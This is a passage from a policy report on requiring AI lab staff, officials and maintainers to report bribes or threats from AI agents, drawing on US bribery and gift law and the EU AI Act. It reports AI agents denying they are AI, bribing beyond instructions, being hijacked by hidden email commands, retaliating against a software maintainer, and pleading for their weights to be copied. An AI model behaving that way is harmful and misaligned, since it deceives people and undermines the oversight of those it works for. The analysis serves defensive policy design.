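Asking the sender is not a reliable test either. The researchers asked three models instructed to play a human direct questions such as "Are you a bot?", and none admitted to being an AI system in any trial. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may respond differently. But a hostile operator could choose whichever model is most likely to deny being an AI system.

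A message might also imitate somebody the engineer knows. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system that imitated one of the researchers, using ten years of that person's private messages. Friends and colleagues then chatted with the system and the real person at the same time, and picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, that result could be due to guessing, so the study does not establish how much knowing someone helps a recipient detect an imitation.

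Software may be no better than people at recognizing AI. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken conversations and found that people judged correctly 73% of the time, while nine AI models averaged 45% and the best reached 63%. Detectors for written text may perform differently, but an employer would need to test any detector before making an employee's legal duty depend on its results.

### What identifiers and records could prove

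People who cannot identify an AI sender from its words might be able to do so from information attached to the message. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed agent identifiers, which link an action to a particular agent and to its user, its developer and the company that deployed it. A user account is different because, as *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) points out, it may separate one customer's activity from another's without containing any information about the AI system involved.

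An identifier serves its purpose only if it leads to somebody who can be held responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes a way to do this, called identity binding, which authenticates a person or company and then links that identity to the agent or its actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes later work that adds credentials for AI agents to OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which are standards for logging in and granting access online.

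Even a well-meaning organisation can lose the link between an agent and its principal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists three reasons why investigators who have identified an agent may still be unable to find its principal: several people may share the account it uses, the agent may serve many people without recording who requested which task, or the organisation may never have connected the agent's identity to a responsible person. The paper argues that existing standards could close these gaps, but *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no technical standard covers the whole chain of delegation, in which a person instructs an agent that may instruct further agents.

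Three other kinds of record could supplement an identifier. Nobody has tested them on an actual offer from an AI system, so the limits in this table are mostly inferred from how the records work.

| Record | What it could establish | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | That an agent took part, which one it was, and who had registered it | A hostile operator can leave it off, and a shared account can hide the principal |
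| Signed message | That the holder of a particular digital key signed exactly this text | A person or a model could have composed the text, and a thief could have used the key |
| Provider's log | Which account used the model, what instructions it received, and what the agent read before making the offer | The office must first find the right provider, and a model on the operator's own computers leaves no such log |
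| Payment record | Which account funded the offer | A refused offer may leave no payment to trace, and the account may be stolen or in a false name |

Of these, only the provider's log could do much to distinguish the four kinds of purpose. If the log shows that the owner told the agent to bribe an engineer, the offer came from the principal. If the owner asked only for a server inventory and the agent came up with the bribe while planning how to get it, the agent exceeded its instructions. If the log shows the agent sorting the owner's mail, opening an email with hidden commands and then writing to the engineer, an outsider probably hijacked it. If the provider has no record of the text, a human may have written it, or the sender may have used a different provider.

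The engineer has no access to any of this. A provider would probably not show another customer's log to a stranger, and might need a legal order before showing it to a security office. She can save what the office needs to begin, such as the full message with its technical headers and any signature or payment address that came with it.

### Laws that require AI systems to identify themselves

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

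The dates have caused some confusion because the EU amended the Act only days earlier. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI systems built into certain regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

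The start date of the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI did not change. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes only one grace period within the article, which applies to a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply with that duty.

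The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) go further than the Act's basic duty when they address agents. The Commission expects providers to design agents that disclose both that they are AI systems and the person on whose behalf they act. If a provider cannot know in advance whether its agent will deal with people, the agent should identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

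If the agent that messaged the engineer followed the guidelines, it would identify itself as an AI system and name a principal. She still might not learn which model it was. The principal's name also would not show whether that principal had ordered the offer, since a hijacked agent could truthfully name its owner.

The law also leaves gaps that matter for bribery. A person who properly reviews an AI-written message and sends it as their own falls outside the duty, so a human recruiter could let a model draft every word. The duty also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, and the European Commission gives the example of an AI undercover agent. Above all, someone willing to bribe is unlikely to care about a labelling rule. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, which may deter an established provider but not a criminal who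 has modified a freely available model.

The United States had no federal law on the identity of AI systems when *AI Identity* appeared in April 2026.

A label is therefore a fairly good sign that an AI system sent a message, although humans occasionally pose as AI systems. An unlabelled message could come from either, because people don't label their own emails and hostile operators won't label their agents'. Patchy labelling could also lead staff who have learned to rely on labels to doubt genuine messages from colleagues. According to *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has documented that people distrust authentic content more when its record of origin is incomplete than when it has none.

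### Should the duty depend on the source or the offer?

The duty could require the engineer to report unsolicited contact whenever she knew or suspected that an AI system was behind it, much as SEAD 3 treats contact with foreign intelligence services. Alternatively, it could require her to report any promise of a benefit for misusing her position, or any threat made for the same purpose, whether the sender was a person, a program or unknown. SEAD 3's clause on enticement, which includes the phrase "regardless of means", already works roughly this way for classified information.

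The two designs miss different things:

| Approach | Duty based on an AI source | Duty based on the offer |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent that passes for a human offers money for a credential | Missed | Covered |
| A human offers money for a credential in an ordinary email | Missed | Covered |
| A human posing as an AI agent offers money for a credential | Covered | Covered |
| An unknown AI agent spends a week befriending the engineer and asks for nothing | Covered if she suspects it | Missed until it makes an offer |
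| An AI agent impersonates her manager and asks for the credential | Missed unless she suspects it | Missed, because it offers no benefit and makes no threat |
| An AI agent pays her for a series of small tasks, each harmless on its own | Covered if she suspects it | Missed unless she sees what the tasks add up to |

A duty based on the source can produce an early report. In the week-long scam experiment, the partners built trust for days before they asked for anything. A duty based on the offer would have begun only on the seventh day, when some volunteers were ready to do as their partner asked. A duty based on the source would also keep AI systems in employees' minds, and the small study in Ramos's review suggests that a warning makes people better at spotting them.

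But that advantage depends on the recipient suspecting something, and the experiments suggest that most people would not. The design is weakest against the most capable systems, because the better an AI system imitates a human, the less likely its target is to have a duty to report it. It is also hard to enforce, because an engineer who had kept quiet about an offer could say that she took the sender for a human. A disciplinary panel would have to find that believable, given the evidence on how well people detect AI systems. Sinan Can Demir, who caught the malware in the British incident, mistook an AI system for a human in good faith.

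If the duty is based on the offer rather than on who made it, the recipient has to report only what she knows, such as whether somebody promised her $20,000 and what they wanted for it. The duty would then also cover bribes from humans, but an employer that wants to hear about an AI agent's bribe presumably wants to hear about a human's too.

The most serious gap is that an inducement can be split into a series of small paid tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar note that workers on RentAHuman saw their immediate instructions but not the purpose behind them. Several postings asked workers to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Someone could divide an attack on a company in the same way, paying one employee to describe the office layout and another to say who is on holiday. Neither payment would look like a bribe to its recipient.

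On balance, the offer is the better trigger for the duty to disclose. An employer could also invite employees to report AI contact that seems strange but involves no offer, and not punish those who don't. That would catch some early approaches without making an employee's job depend on guessing whether an AI wrote a message.

The engineer's report should describe what she observed. She would forward the original message, state what the sender offered and asked for, and note any name, account, signature or payment address. If the sender claimed to be human or an AI system, she would report it as the sender's claim. The form could ask whether she thinks an AI system was involved and why, but answering should be optional.

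The receiving office would investigate where an offer came from. It could check signatures, follow payment addresses and ask providers for logs. It could also compare reports, which no single recipient can do. On RentAHuman, one account posted under three names. A worker who saw one of those names had no reason to connect it with the others, but anyone who compared the account identifiers could see that the postings came from the same account. If five employees reported similar offers that had all arrived within two minutes, the office would have evidence of automation that none of the five had.

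The office should record separately whether a machine wrote the message, which system it was and whose purpose it served, and allow "unknown" for each. A single box marked "AI" or "human" would encourage staff to guess, and the statistics would count hijacked agents together with obedient ones. The answer about purpose may take months or never come. The office can still replace the credential and warn the engineer's colleagues the same day, because neither step requires knowing who sent the message.

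## What separates an inducement from ordinary helpfulness?

A duty to disclose offers must define what counts as an offer. This is harder for AI systems than for strangers, because people use AI systems to get something of value. In one ordinary morning, the engineer's coding assistant might fix a script that would have taken her two hours to fix, draft an awkward email, and ask to read a database so that it can finish a third job. The last exchange resembles a bribe, since the assistant promises a benefit and asks for access. If she had to report every AI system that offered her something of value, she would have to report all three exchanges.

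### What bribery law adds to "anything of value"

The main US bribery statute for federal officials also uses a broad phrase, "anything of value", but other parts of the statute narrow it. The Justice Department's *Bribery Of Public Officials* explains that it contains two offences. Bribery means giving an official something "with intent to influence" an official act or, for the official, accepting something in return for being influenced. The lesser offence, usually called an illegal gratuity, covers something given or accepted "for or because of" an official act. Bribery requires an exchange, which the Justice Department's *Particular Elements* compares to a contract, while a gratuity may be a thank-you nobody arranged beforehand. An official faces up to 15 years in prison for taking a bribe and up to two for taking a gratuity.

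In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a federal statute on state and local officials covers rewards as well as bribes. James Snyder was mayor of Portage, Indiana, when the city awarded a local company about $1.1 million in contracts for rubbish trucks. The following year the company gave him a cheque for $13,000. He said it was for consulting work, but prosecutors called it a reward for the contracts, and a jury convicted him. The Court ruled for Snyder by six votes to three, holding that the statute covers bribes but not rewards that nobody had agreed on before the official acted. A payment made afterwards can still be a bribe if the two sides agreed on it beforehand.

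That point about timing also applies to AI systems. If an agent promises to pay the engineer next year for a credential she gives it now, it has already offered her a bribe.

The exemption for later rewards suits a reporting duty less well. Suppose an agent asks the engineer for access without mentioning money, she approves the request, and $500 arrives the next day. She cannot know whether the payment is thanks or preparation for a larger request. A criminal court has good reason to give an official the benefit of that doubt, but a security office that is only asking for a report does not. A reporting duty should therefore cover unexpected rewards for sensitive acts.

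A reporting duty should also leave out bribery law's intent requirement. Prosecutors can use subpoenas and witnesses to prove intent, but an engineer deciding whether to report an offer has only the message.

The statute's definition of an official act, reproduced by Justia, covers a decision or action on any question or matter that may be pending before an official. Leaving a monitoring tool switched off over a weekend would not obviously qualify. However, the bribery offence also covers officials who accept something for acting, or failing to act, in violation of their duties. An AI version needs to cover omissions too, because failing to act can be among the most useful things an engineer does for an attacker.

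In *Snyder*, the U.S. Supreme Court also warned about vague rules. The government had argued that its reading would spare "innocuous" gratuities, but it could not say where that category ended. The Court asked whether a $100 doughnut-shop gift card for a rubbish collector would be wrongful, and whether students could take their professor out for a cheap meal, or for a steak. It concluded that officials would have to guess, and could face up to ten years in prison if they guessed wrong. It contrasted this with the gift rules for federal employees, which set out limits and exceptions with many worked examples. An engineer who failed to report an "improper" offer from an AI system would face a less severe penalty, but she could still lose her job even though nobody had defined "improper" for her.

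### How the gift rules deal with everyday benefits

Those rules define a gift almost as broadly as "anything of value". The definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*, includes any favour, discount or other item with monetary value, as well as services and training. Without its exclusions, it would cover an AI system's help with a script. It excludes benefits available to the public, anything the government pays for or secures under a contract, and anything for which the employee pays market value.

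These exclusions would exempt nearly all ordinary AI assistance from the duty. The engineer's employer has bought the coding assistant. Any free chatbot she uses at home is available to everyone, and if she subscribes to a better one, she pays the market price. The exclusions are the most useful part of the gift rules for an AI duty because she can apply them without working out what the help is worth or why the system gave it.

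The exclusion for public offers sensibly leaves out offers to groups that people belong to only through their jobs. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exceptions to the prohibition for acceptance of certain gifts*, a company offers a discount on computers to every procurement official in a large organisation, public or private. A government procurement official may not use it to buy a computer for herself, because she belongs to the group only through her job. By the same reasoning, a free subscription for everyone who guards model weights would not be a public offer, however many people received it.

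When a benefit does count as a gift, a federal employee may accept it if it is unsolicited and worth no more than $20 on one occasion, up to $50 a year from one source. Cash is never allowed. A $15 gift card from a coffee chain is acceptable, but one issued by a bank is not, because it works like cash. The $20 limit dates from 1992. According to FEDweek, the Office of Government Ethics kept it in a later revision, while accepting that $20 might no longer buy as much.

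The $20 gift limit does not apply when the giver attaches a condition, so a reporting duty should not use a similar minimum to keep out trivial offers. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations, a software contractor offers an Energy Department employee a $15 restaurant card for recommending its products. The employee may not accept the card, even though it is worth less than $20, because it depends on an official act. An offer of $15 for a server credential should be reportable for the same reason. It may also be more informative than a large offer, since someone sending $15 offers is probably sending many of them.

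Two features of AI systems make a minimum even less suitable. Much of what they could offer has no market price, such as an introduction, a good reference, or a share of wealth that does not yet exist. They can also easily split an offer into smaller ones. The gift rules cover splitting by human givers. If four employees of one contractor each give an official a $10 gift, all four gifts count towards the contractor's $50 limit. This works because the official knows who employs them. If one operator's ten agents wrote to the engineer under ten names, she would have no way to add up their offers.

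DCSA's questionnaire makes a similar distinction for contacts rather than gifts. It exempts ordinary commercial, social and professional exchanges, but not opportunities aimed at the covered person. This is a reasonable way to distinguish a recruiter's approach from a shop's advertisement, because a human who writes a personal message has usually chosen its recipient. A personal message is weaker evidence of targeting when it comes from an AI system, which can put the recipient's name, job title and a remark about their latest project into each of a million messages.

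### Two conditions and three warning signs

These rules can be combined into a test. An approach would be a reportable inducement if it met both of these conditions:

- Someone offers, promises or gives a benefit outside the service that the system was deployed to provide.
- The words or circumstances tie that benefit to a sensitive act.

The test comes from reasoning about how to design the duty, and nobody has tried it on real offers from AI systems. When the sender is human, or when it is unknown whether the sender is a human or an AI, the first condition means a benefit outside the two sides' ordinary dealings.

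An inducement can benefit someone other than the covered person. Under the gift rules, an employee indirectly accepts a gift if she knowingly lets it go to her spouse or child because of their relationship, or if she names a charity to receive it. An AI duty should follow the same approach, because an engineer who would never take $20,000 for herself might hesitate to refuse if an agent offered to pay for her father's operation.

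An offer is most clearly tied to a sensitive act when the sender states the tie, as in "$20,000 for the credential". A tie can also exist when the sender makes an offer and a request close together without connecting them, or when the sender makes an offer to a covered person who is about to make a decision that affects the sender or its principal.

US procurement law already has a reporting duty based on position. *Actions required of procurement officers when contacted regarding non-Federal employment* (2023), a section of the U.S. Code, covers officials who work substantially on a federal contract above a certain size. If a bidder contacts such an official about a job, the official must promptly report the contact in writing to a supervisor and an ethics official, and then either reject the possibility of a job or withdraw from the procurement until the agency allows a return. The duty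 applies even if the bidder did not mention the contract and had no improper purpose. Officials can therefore comply without accusing anybody, which probably makes reporting easier.

The harder case is an assistant that asks to read a database before it can finish its work. Like someone offering a bribe, it offers a benefit and asks for access, sometimes to something sensitive. The request is not a bribe if the assistant needs that access to do the work, as it would to repair the database. But if it offered to repair the database in return for access to the model weights, which the repair does not require, that would be a bribe.

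This distinction also deals with a gap in the first condition. An assistant might offer only its normal service but make it conditional, for example by promising to finish the repair properly if the engineer switches off a monitoring tool. Bargaining over the repair is not part of what the system was deployed to do, even though the repair itself is. The engineer should treat such an offer as an outside benefit, or as a threat if the assistant says it will otherwise leave the database broken.

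Engineers sometimes disagree about what a task requires. An agent may ask for broad permissions because its designers were careless, and a deceptive one could invent a technical reason for access it does not need. The engineer only has to judge whether the reason is plausible, as she would with a colleague's request. This test will miss deception in which a false reason fools her.

Three further signs should raise suspicion without being necessary:

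| Sign | Why it raises suspicion | Why it is neither necessary nor enough |
|---|---|---|
| A request for secrecy | It keeps colleagues and the security office from intervening | A bribe can work in the open, and much legitimate business is confidential |
| Personal targeting | It suggests that the sender knows what the recipient can do | AI systems personalise routine messages cheaply |
| Repetition | It suggests persistence, or an attempt to build an obligation | A single offer may be enough, and software sends reminders all the time |

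Under the gift rules, an employee deciding whether to decline a permitted gift may consider its value, its timing, the giver's interests, and whether accepting it would provide the giver with disproportionate access. No single factor is decisive. In one example, a Peace Corps employee who buys office supplies turns down a vendor's lunch worth less than $20 because the offer follows a sales presentation.

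The signs would matter most when one condition is clear and the other is doubtful. Suppose an unknown agent offers the engineer a well-paid consulting job and asks general questions about her work. The job is an outside benefit, but its tie to a sensitive act is uncertain. If the agent also asks her not to tell her employer, she should report the offer. An employer should punish a failure to report only when both conditions were clear, since an engineer who misjudged a doubtful case would be in the position that troubled the Court in *Snyder*.

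### Eight cases

| Case | Outside benefit? | Tied to a sensitive act? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's coding assistant fixes a script | No | No | No report |
| An assistant praises the engineer's judgement, then asks for access to a server | No | Yes | No duty, but she may report it |
| An agent pays her $30 to photograph a shop window | Yes | No | No duty |
| A company's agent offers to introduce a regulator to a recruiter while she is reviewing the company's product | Yes | Yes, through the pending decision | Report |
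| A chatbot gives her investment tips when she asks | No | No | No report |
| An AI system promises her a future reward for leaking a model | Yes | Yes | Report |
| An AI system tells her that it suffers and asks her to copy its weights to a safe place | No | Yes | No duty to report an inducement |
| An agent threatens to publish her messages unless she skips a safety test | No | Yes | Report as coercion |

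Praise is the least comfortable exclusion from the definition of an inducement, because a compliment just before a request can work well. People who write about recruitment by intelligence services would recognise the method. But chatbots compliment their users constantly, so a duty to report praise would be impossible to take seriously. An assistant's offer to tell a user's manager how good she is would count as an inducement, because a recommendation could help her career.

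The paid errand resembles the tasks on RentAHuman, and whether she should report it depends on what she is asked to photograph. Photographing a shop window is harmless. If the task is to photograph the badge readers at her office, she is being paid to use access that her job gives her, and she should report it. The test will still miss a plan split into tasks that each look as harmless as photographing a shop window.

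The agent's employer has a decision pending before the regulator, so she would report the introduction even if nobody mentioned the review. The procurement statute probably would not cover this case, because it concerns contacts from bidders about possible employment, and the recruiter may work for an unrelated firm. A duty to disclose AI inducements should cover it, because an agent can arrange a favour through a third party as easily as it can offer one directly. If the regulator had asked her own job-search assistant for openings and it had listed the company, that would have been an ordinary service. She would not need to report it as an approach, though she might need to declare a conflict of interest.

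The same investment tip can be a service from one source and an inducement from another. A general chatbot that suggests an index fund is doing what it was deployed to do. But if a supplier's negotiating agent tells the engineer that the supplier's shares will rise next week, just before she decides whether to approve its software, the agent has offered her something valuable and a reason to approve. The gift rules let employees accept educational materials worth up to $100 a year from one source. An AI duty could treat reports and manuals just as leniently, but a private share tip is closer to cash.

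Dassanayake and colleagues describe a scenario in which an engineer is promised a reward for leaking a model. This promise easily meets both conditions, even if the engineer thinks it is empty.

When the AI system appeals to its own welfare, by contrast, it offers the engineer nothing and asks her to do something for its benefit. If it added that future AI systems would remember and reward those who had helped, it would be offering an inducement. Without that claim, it is making an argument, and whether the duty should cover arguments is a separate question.

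### Favours that build up slowly

Suppose an agent finds the engineer on a programming forum. In January it repairs her personal website for free. In February it gets her a ticket to a sold-out concert. In March it asks her for a credential without mentioning either favour. The agent does not tie the favours to a sensitive act when it does them, and it offers no benefit with the March request, so no single message meets both conditions.

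American law considers the overall pattern of such conduct. According to the Justice Department, prosecutors can prove the exchange in a bribery case by showing a pattern of payments and official acts. The gift rules in the Code of Federal Regulations give the example of a purchasing agent at a veterans' hospital who meets drug company representatives at lunchtime three days a week, when they bring the agent a sandwich and a soft drink. Each lunch costs less than $6 and no company exceeds the $50 annual limit, but the rules treat regularly accepting the lunches as improper.

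A reporting duty could cover favours given well before a request by requiring people to look back. When asked for a sensitive act, the engineer would consider whether the same source had given her any outside benefit in the past year and, if so, report both the benefit and the request. A year is somewhat arbitrary, but a fixed period is easier to apply than "recently". Her duty to report would begin in March, later than a security office would like but before she hands over the credential.

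The gift rules allow presents from friends. Whether a present qualifies depends partly on the history of the relationship and on who pays. In one example, someone who works for a contractor offers a pair of $30 concert tickets to a Peace Corps employee they are connected to on social media. The employee may not accept them as a gift from a friend, because the two met through work and have had hardly any personal contact. An AI agent could easily supply that personal contact. In the scam experiment described earlier, a week of texting was enough to win many volunteers' trust. A duty to disclose AI inducements should therefore have no exception for friendship once the AI asks for a sensitive act.

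Looking back would fail if the agent used a different name in March. It would also leave out goodwill from ordinary service. After a year of excellent help from the company's coding assistant, the engineer may approve its requests with little scrutiny, even though she has received no outside benefit. Counting that help as an inducement would make nearly every request from a trusted tool reportable. Access limits that don't depend on her vigilance are a better protection here.

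### Tests and approved negotiations

Some people will receive offers from AI systems as part of their job. A researcher might give a model a payment tool and a simulated manager with debts to find out whether the model tries to bribe him. If she had to report every offer, she would be sending the security office her own experimental data. The duty should exempt offers to fictional people in an authorised test that the researcher knows about and records.

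The exemption should not cover offers the model makes to her. If the model wrote that it had recognised the test and would help with her next paper if she left this result out, she would have to report the offer. Nor should the exemption cover people who don't know about the test. In the British incident, the agent's task was legitimate, but the maintainer it pressured had no part in the exercise. An employer might also send its staff fake offers, as many already do with fake phishing emails. Staff would have to report these as if they were real, since the test would be pointless if people could avoid reporting an offer by guessing that it was fake.

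Companies may also begin to negotiate deliberately with AI systems. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), which Forethought labels a rough note, starts from the problem that developers routinely lie to their models in tests, which gives a model good reason to doubt a genuine offer. It proposes that a company reserve a pair of special markers for statements it promises are true. Only designated administrators could authorise their use, the company would log each use, and a compliance officer would review the log every quarter. In some adversarial tests, the company could still put false statements between the markers if it had trained the model not to rely on them.

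The draft covers offers from a company to its AI systems, but not what staff should do when a system makes a counter-offer, as usually happens in bargaining. If the company offered a model extra computing time for an honest account of its goals, the model might reply that for twice as much it would also describe a flaw in the company's monitoring. The model would then be offering a benefit outside its normal service in return for a sensitive act, because the administrator has the power to grant computing time. Under the test as stated, she would have to report nearly every round of a negotiation her employer had asked her to conduct.

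An exemption for approved negotiations could have three requirements: the company has authorised the negotiator, it logs the exchange, and any benefit goes to the company. The last matters most. The gift rules also distinguish benefits to the employer from benefits to the employee. In one example, the Environmental Protection Agency had accepted a conference organiser's payment of an employee's travel costs, but a gift basket from a sponsor was still a gift to the employee, subject to the usual $20 limit. Similarly, if the model offered to help the administrator's own career, she would have to report the offer, even though the conversation was approved and logged.

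The engineer could not use this exemption because she is not an authorised negotiator. An agent might assure her that her company had already approved their arrangement. She should report that assurance too, because it may be false, and if it is true the security office can confirm it in a minute.

### Should threats and arguments count?

The case for including coercion is strong. Threats are easy to recognise, SEAD 3 already covers them, and the record of AI behaviour contains threats and reprisals but no bribes.

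The main objection to covering threats is that the person reporting is a victim. An engineer whom an agent is blackmailing over an affair would have to either expose herself to her employer or break the rule, and the agent could use the violation as further leverage. This is a good reason to limit what she must disclose, but a weaker reason to exempt threats, because then nothing would require her to warn the office that someone was trying to control her decisions. She could report that she had been threatened and what act was demanded, but keep the affair private unless an investigator showed a need to know about it.

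Threats, like benefits, need a boundary. An assistant that tells a user the release may crash if she skips a test is giving a warning, since it would not cause the crash. A compliance tool that says it will notify her manager if she skips the test controls the consequence, but notifying managers is its job. An agent that offers to keep quiet about the skipped test in exchange for a credential is using the information to pressure her, and she should report the offer even if she did skip the test. The duty should also cover reprisals that follow a refusal without an earlier threat, as when an AI agent publicly attacked the matplotlib maintainer.

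Persuasion is a much harder case. The best argument for including it is that AI systems are good at it, as the fundraising experiment showed. A rule limited to offers and threats would also give an operator one more reason to use arguments instead.

But the engineer would struggle to know when such a duty applied. She reads AI-written arguments all day, about software design, schedules, and perhaps whether a release is safe. Some of them change her mind, often because they are right. If she had to report every argument that influenced a sensitive act, she would be reporting much of her work. The duty could be limited to manipulative arguments, but then she would need to recognise when she had been manipulated, which people are badly placed to do.

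The duty would also intrude on what she thinks. Suppose that after a long conversation with a model, she comes to believe that AI systems can suffer, or that her company should publish its model weights. Serious people hold both views. Requiring her to report the conversation would give her employer a record of her opinions, and colleagues who heard about it might stop discussing these subjects with AI systems or with one another. AI welfare researchers could hardly do their jobs under such a rule. A definition this vague would also flood the reporting office.

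Covering only arguments that end in a request for a sensitive act would improve the rule, since it would then depend on what the system asked for rather than what the person believed. But the narrower rule would still cover a great deal of routine work, because tools request access and approval all day, usually with reasons attached. Where a request is plainly illegitimate, such as a plea to copy model weights to an outside server, a company's ordinary rules on security incidents should already require a report, whatever argument came with it.

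The mandatory duty should therefore cover inducement and coercion but not persuasion. For persuasion, an employer could invite voluntary reports when an AI system has pressed someone to perform a sensitive act that its task did not require. The form should record what the system pressed the person to do, but not whether the person agreed.

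## Who should be required to report, and under what law?

Only someone who can perform a sensitive act can receive a real offer for one, so the duty applies to far fewer people than AI agents can contact. Some of these people are easier to bind than others. The engineer's employer can add a reporting rule to her employment contract. No one has similar authority over an unpaid volunteer who maintains software that thousands of companies install, though one bad approval from him could do as much damage as misuse of her credential.

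### The American test for a sensitive position

SEAD 3 covers people who have access to classified information or hold a "sensitive position". The Security Executive Agent defines a sensitive position as one, within or in support of a government agency, whose occupant could use it to cause a "material adverse effect on national security". The occupant can be an employee, a member of the military or a contractor, and doesn't need access to classified information. For example, a technician without such access who could cut the power to a military base might qualify.

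This test suits sensitive acts because it depends on what a person could do, not on what they know. The engineer would probably meet the first half, since a hostile state could gain a good deal from the weights of a leading model. She does not meet the second half if her company's servers do no work for an agency. That half may exclude fewer laboratory staff than it used to, because AI models now run on classified US military networks, according to Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. Anyone who maintains a model there presumably has a clearance and already comes under SEAD 3, while a colleague who guards the same weights in the company's own data centre may not.

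Everybody the directive covers must report private foreign travel, certain foreign contacts and worrying behaviour by colleagues. People with Secret access, or in the less critical sensitive positions, must also report matters such as arrests, foreign passports and seriously overdue debts. People with Top Secret access, or in critical positions, must report all of this and more, including marriages, live-in partners, foreign property, and foreign roommates who stay more than 30 days.

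Greater access mostly brings more intrusion into private life, while the clause on attempted enticement and coercion is the same in both tiers. An AI version could therefore do without tiers, because reporting an offer for a server credential need not reveal much about the recipient's life. A company might still train some staff more often than others.

SEAD 3 leaves out the President, the Vice President, state governors, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and the federal judges whom the President appoints. It does cover other people who work for Congress or the courts, if the executive branch investigated them before they received access to classified information.

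The directive gives no reason for these exclusions, but the separation of powers is a likely one. An agency can punish a failure to report by withdrawing someone's clearance. If an executive official could do that to a senator or a judge, the executive would gain power over the people who are supposed to check it. This reasoning applies whether the approach came from a spy or an AI system, because it concerns who does the punishing.

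AI systems make it riskier to leave legislators out of the reporting duty. A foreign intelligence service needs an officer and a lot of time to cultivate one legislator, whereas an AI agent could write a personal message to all 535 members of Congress in an afternoon. Legislators also vote as a group, and in Dal Bó's model an outsider could buy a majority cheaply if the members trusted the outsider's promises.

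Each branch of government could require its own members to report. A chamber of Congress could add the duty to its ethics rules and have reports sent to its own ethics office, and the courts could do the same for judges. The chamber could begin with staff, who often open a legislator's mail and would see an AI agent's message first. The President is a special case because no official who received the President's reports could punish a failure to report.

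Companies have no such constitutional reason to exempt the people at the top. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation that month into reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted the company's chief executive. A chief executive can approve a release or overrule a security team, and is easy to find. If the security team works for the chief executive, the chief executive's disclosure should go to a member of the board.

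### Comparing eight groups

The table below extends the American test from national security to serious harm of any kind and applies it to eight groups. The exposure ratings are rough judgements, because nobody has yet documented an AI system offering an inducement to anyone in these groups.

| Group | Sensitive act | Likely exposure | Legal basis | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff with access to weights, training or release decisions | Handing over a credential, altering a training run, approving a release | High | Employment contract, plus a clearance condition for a few | Access may be so wide that the duty covers most of the company |
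| Laboratory safety and security staff | Ignoring an alert, switching off monitoring | High, including from the company's own models | Employment contract | Some of them would also handle the reports |
| Outside evaluators | Leaving a bad result out of an assessment | Moderate | Contract, and possibly state rules for auditors | Reporting to the developer could compromise their independence |
| Regulators and procurement officials | Approving a product, choosing a supplier | Moderate | Ethics rules and procurement law, plus a clearance condition for some | It overlaps with existing rules on gifts and bribes |
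| Legislators | Voting, delaying a bill | High, since anyone can write to them | Ethics rules of their own chamber | Promises of support are a normal part of politics |
| Operators of critical infrastructure | Granting remote access, overriding an alarm | Unknown | Employment contract or sector regulation | Small operators may have no security office |
| Maintainers of widely used software | Approving a code change | High, since an AI agent has already pressured one | None for volunteers | Unpaid people would carry the burden |
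| The public | Rarely any | High for fraud, low for sensitive acts | None without a new statute | The state would compel private people to speak |

The duty to report should start with laboratory staff, because their employers already expect people to try to bribe them. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes training sessions in which OpenAI warned employees that outsiders might offer them money, listen to them in cafés or try to seduce them. Anthropic and Google have given their staff similar warnings. These companies would need to add only one sentence to require staff to report such offers, including offers made by AI systems.

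At least one laboratory also has staff who could receive the reports. Anthropic hired nine employees for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025, and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*).

A recent case shows why a security team would want early reports and how easily a duty to report could miss what matters. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that he has pleaded not guilty. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyer has stressed that prosecutors charged him only under a law on recordings, not with stealing trade secrets or acting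 for a foreign power.

Nothing in these accounts connects the job offer to the device or to any other improper act. A rule that requires such a connection would not have obliged the engineer to report the offer, although a security team would probably have liked to know about it. A rule broad enough to cover the offer would also cover every recruiter's message to a laboratory's staff.

NDTV also describes a practical problem with defining the group by access. Anyone who could open OpenAI's code could see technical details of many of the company's projects. A duty based on access would cover a large share of the workforce, including people who don't know they hold anything valuable. A company could instead list the acts it wants to protect and notify the people who can perform them. Restricting access would shorten the list and protect the company even if nobody reported anything.

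Nationality is a poor way to choose who reports. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that US laboratories can keep recruiting the best researchers from abroad if they vet staff according to risk. The duty to report should also depend on risk. An AI agent looking for a credential will write to whoever holds one, so a duty that bound only foreign staff would insult them and leave out most of the people an agent would have reason to bribe. The duty also can't depend on the nationality of whoever makes the approach, as it does for holders of Australian federal clearances, because a program has no nationality.

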